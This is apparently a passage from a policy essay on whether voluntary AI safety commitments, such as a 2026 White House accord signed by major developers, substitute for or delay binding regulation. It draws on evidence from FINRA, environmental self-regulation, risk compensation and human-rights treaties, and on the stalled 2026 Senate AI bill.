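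Responsible Care's record supports these objections, but FINRA is a much stronger model. American law requires almost every brokerage that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine its members or expel them from the business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. The AI body would meet most of Wheeler and Levin's conditions if it copied all of this, but it would be closer to Responsible Care if it copied only the private funding and the name.

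Public supervision would also ease the antitrust problem with a joint slowdown. King and Lenox cite antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association could hardly punish its members.

An AI body modeled closely on FINRA would still have weaknesses. FINRA has thousands of members and can risk offending any one of them, but an AI body might get most of its money from about six companies. A compulsory levy, which a company couldn't withhold after a bad review, would reduce the pressure to please them. FINRA and the SEC both missed Bernard Madoff's fraud, so two layers of oversight can fail together. And a check 30 days before launch, like the government's existing review, would miss harm that occurs while a company is using a model internally.

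ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body. The obvious incentive is access to American customers, and losing buyers did get factories in Bangladesh to change. That incentive would be weaker for a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights, since anyone can download them.

Hassabis's plan is weakest at the start, because a company that failed the assessment could release its model anyway until membership became compulsory. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasts his body, which would begin as voluntary, with the federal agency that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants, which could block a release from its first day. A voluntary body is quicker to set up, and Hassabis hoped to have his running before the end of 2026. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and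 Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Congress could attach that duty and a date for compulsory membership to the voluntary body from the beginning.

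## How a weak promise can increase risk

Some critics think weak promises are harmful and not merely useless. Congress may see less need to act if a voluntary body already seems to be handling the problem. People who feel reassured may stop asking for binding rules, and users, staff or governments may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. A careless company can also sign the same document as a careful one and look just as good.

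### Losing interest in binding rules

The most direct evidence of displacement comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies limited their own pollution through voluntary programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

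The result about membership is a problem for AI because a safety promise works best when every rival joins, but wider membership may also make the promise better at displacing a law. The White House accord of 2026 doesn't include Microsoft and Amazon, so it should reassure people a little less than an accord that included every developer.

Experiments have had mixed results. In two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, company announcements sometimes increased public support for legislation, depending on people's politics. An announcement can lead people to think somebody is dealing with the problem, but it can also draw their attention to a problem they had ignored.

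*Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, suggests a way to limit displacement. People were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a painless measure that enrolled households in green energy unless they opted out. This effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the painless measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. A government could likewise announce a safety promise with a list of what the promise leaves out. The White House did nearly the opposite, and a CBS News headline included a description of the accord as "almost like a constitution".

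Companies may also make safety promises in order to avoid regulation. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad model a contest between companies, activists and a regulator. In their model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Delaying controls on ordinary pollution by two years allows roughly two more years of pollution. If AI could cause a catastrophe during a similar delay, the harm might far outweigh the administrative savings.

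Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on AI promises, though it would be cheap. Researchers could show the accord to half of a sample, then ask everyone whether Congress should require safety reviews. If 70% of those who hadn't seen the accord said yes, about 1,400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a five-point fall. The experiment would be worth repeating with congressional staff, because a fall in public support doesn't necessarily change how legislators vote.

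### Taking more risk because someone promised safety

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to a safety measure by being less careful. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that new safety rules for American cars had saved no lives overall, because drivers took more risks and endangered pedestrians. If every safety measure were offset this way, even excellent AI safeguards might achieve little.

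Some field evidence supports Peltzman. Researchers followed a Munich taxi fleet in which some cabs had anti-lock brakes and otherwise similar cabs did not. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers drove less carefully.

But compensation is often small or absent, so reassurance does not always cancel the benefit of a safety measure. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat belt use reduced American traffic deaths, and they found no significant evidence that it made drivers careless. A 2019 review of 23 studies of bicycle helmets found that 18 did not support the idea that helmets encourage risky behaviour. Only two clearly supported it, and both came from the same laboratory.

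A weak promise has less benefit to cancel, however. Suppose a real safeguard halves the chance that an AI agent causes serious damage each time a company uses it. The company would have to use the agent twice as often to bring the total risk back to where it was. If a promise reduces the chance by only 2%, an increase in use of just over 2% is enough. If the promise changes nothing, any extra use makes things worse. (These numbers are invented.)

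James Hedlund, a road safety researcher, concluded in 2000 that people are more likely to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk when they notice it, feel its effect, have a reason to take more risk and are free to do so. Few ordinary chatbot users could name the accord, so it is unlikely to change how most of them behave. A hospital or ministry deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records is a more worrying case, because its managers may well ask about safety commitments and the agent could save them a lot of money.

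Some evidence suggests that assurances affect people's willingness to use AI. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues asked 302 people about labels certifying that an AI system was trustworthy. The labels increased people's trust and their stated willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. This would be good if the label were accurate. But the participants were responding to descriptions, and a certifier's label is more specific than a promise by six chief executives.

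There is even less evidence about developers' own staff. An engineer who knows that an external auditor will look at a safeguard later might check it less thoroughly, or more thoroughly to avoid embarrassment. Anthropic's experience with its filters fits the second possibility better.

### Giving poor performers a good name

Oona Hathaway, a professor of international law, studied a similar problem in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002). She compared the treaty memberships of 166 countries over nearly forty years with their records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally behaved better than those that hadn't. But after she controlled for other differences between countries, ratification was quite often associated with worse conduct than expected, though the results were more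 favourable for full democracies.

Hathaway's explanation was that ratifying a treaty lets a government express support for human rights without doing much about them. If few people check its conduct, ratification may relieve the pressure to improve. A government that tortures prisoners could then gain more from ratifying than one that had already stopped, because it has more criticism to deflect.

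Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks replied in 2003 that the data couldn't support such a conclusion. Ratification is one step in a longer process, so comparing conduct before and after it may miss changes that began earlier. A government that opens its prisons to observers may also appear to torture more people only because outsiders now hear about more of the cases.

Governments choose whether to ratify, as they chose whether to accept the IMF's Article VIII. In 2010, Daniel Hill accounted for this by matching countries that had ratified with similar ones that hadn't. He still found worse conduct among members of the treaties on torture and on civil and political rights, but better conduct among members of the treaty on women's rights.

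Christopher Fariss raised a more serious problem in 2014. Human rights monitors have become stricter and may now count abuses they would have ignored in 1980, so a country whose conduct never changed would seem to get worse. Because more countries joined the torture convention over the same period, joining would seem to have made their conduct worse. When Fariss allowed for the stricter standard, membership was associated with better conduct. Other scholars dispute how much the standard changed, and his result doesn't prove that the convention improved conduct. But it makes Hathaway's finding too uncertain to use as evidence that signing generally makes conduct worse.

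The accord could mislead people even without that stronger claim. The Future of Life Institute's grades in July 2026 ranged from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI, yet both companies later signed the same text. Someone who knew only that a company had signed could not tell whether its safety practices were closer to Anthropic's or xAI's. If people judge companies by whether they signed, Anthropic gains less from its extra work and xAI has less reason to catch up. Published audit results would help by letting customers compare the companies' conduct.

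The fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, shows how badly a certificate can mislead. On 11 September 2012 more than 250 workers died there, many trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. About three weeks earlier, the Italian firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety, relying on a local contractor for the inspection.

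A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money. The arson doesn't explain why so many people couldn't get out. Anyone who walked through the building and tried the doors could have found the danger, so missing it was a worse failure than missing an obscure flaw in an AI model.

The certificate may still not have increased the number of deaths. The factory's main customer, the German discount chain KiK, had been buying from it for years before it was certified, and the three weeks between certification and the deaths left little time for anyone to place new orders or cancel repairs because of the certificate. To show that certification made the workers less safe, we would need evidence that buyers or officials would otherwise have demanded changes. The longer record of audits that KiK relied on more plausibly caused that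 kind of harm than the SA8000 certificate alone.

### Did the promises of 2023 delay the law?

Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. If the first White House commitments had displaced regulation, governments should have adopted fewer binding rules, or adopted them more slowly, after July 2023.

The White House's voluntary AI commitments don't appear to have prevented binding rules. In October 2023, three months after the first companies signed them, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report their largest training runs to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments stayed in place.

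Europe is a clearer test because governments there openly proposed self-regulation as a substitute for law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct for general-purpose AI models, initially without sanctions. They mostly lost, and the EU AI Act put binding duties on the developers of these models. The companies' promises may have made the proposal easier to defend, but they didn't prevent the law.

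California and New York have also passed laws on safety frameworks since 2023, and California's law built on the voluntary frameworks. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, warning that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models. A law can also reassure people too much, and opponents of regulation can use the argument about false security as easily as its supporters can.

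If the 2023 promises delayed regulation, they most plausibly did so in Congress, which still hasn't passed a general AI safety law. But Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law. Nobody can say whether it would have acted sooner on AI without the promises, because there is no comparable case to check against. The evidence shows that voluntary promises don't stop regulation everywhere, but they may have delayed Congress by a few months or reduced support for a law by a few votes.

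### The Senate bill and the accord

The Senate bill can be examined more closely because reporters covered the talks day by day before the accord. In mid-September, senators from both parties were discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have asked companies to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws.

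The talks were already in trouble. On 11 September, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. Three days later, Senate majority leader John Thune said guardrails for frontier models made sense to him, but Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 16 September the chance of passing anything before the November elections was essentially gone.

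The release of the accord can't have caused the standstill in the Senate talks, though senators may have known that the companies were preparing something. Everett and Gold (2026) reported the standstill in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on the morning of 29 September, hours before the White House released the accord. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told them there was still no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that". The committee would not act before the election.

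Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with enforceable standards and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that a federal law must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also warned against hasty legislation and emphasised competition with China. Roll Call doesn't report that he cited the accord.

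Outside the White House, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, committed to no legislation and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles", with its internal controls and layers of review. This is the best direct evidence in the episode that the promise displaced legislation, because a leader who can keep bills off the House floor offered it in place of a plan for a law. But it doesn't show that he would have supported a law without the promise.

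Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, saw the White House meeting as a way to start the process. He wanted Congress to learn which self-imposed rules the companies thought they could operate under, perhaps with some form of certification. If enough senators share his view, the accord could make a law more likely.

The accord probably had little effect on the Senate bill before the election. If the bill had only a 5% chance of passing in 2026, the accord could have lowered that chance by at most 5 percentage points, well below the 15-point drop that cancelled the promise's benefit in the earlier invented example. The accord could have a larger effect in 2027 if a serious bill comes close to passing and the accord leads a few undecided members to think the companies deserve more time.

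### The public and the people who can block a law

Americans don't seem reassured. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, nine days after the signing, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) found that 91% wanted safety guardrails and 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. That distrust should limit how much those leaders' promises can reassure the public.

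These polls don't measure the accord's effect, because nobody polled a comparable group who had never heard of it. The share who think AI is moving too fast might have been 68% or 60% without the accord. But there was clearly still public demand for rules after the accord.

Advocacy groups weren't satisfied with voluntary promises either. Two weeks before the accord, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory standards and independent audits, though they acknowledged that companies had made progress through voluntary agreements. The activists in the pollution experiments responded differently. People who campaign on AI for a living may be harder to reassure than members of a conservation group, and the summer's incidents had given them new reasons for doubt.

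A promise can still displace a law without reassuring the public. In Washington, a Speaker can decline to schedule a vote, a committee chairman can hold up a bill, and a president can veto it. Some of them may sincerely believe the companies now have the risk under control. Others may have opposed regulation all along and welcome a respectable reason to refuse. For this second group, the promise matters only if it makes refusing less unpopular with voters, and voters this worried are unlikely to accept the excuse for long.

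Legislators have remained interested in AI safety since September. Newsweek reported in December that members of Congress were preparing AI safety measures for the session that begins in January, and the title of the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) indicates that Democrats were planning further action. These plans may not produce a law, but they suggest that the accord has not ended the debate.

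The greater danger may be to existing laws. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, and ARI and its allies urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards. Supporters of an override could cite the accord's auditors and board committees as evidence that the state laws are no longer needed.
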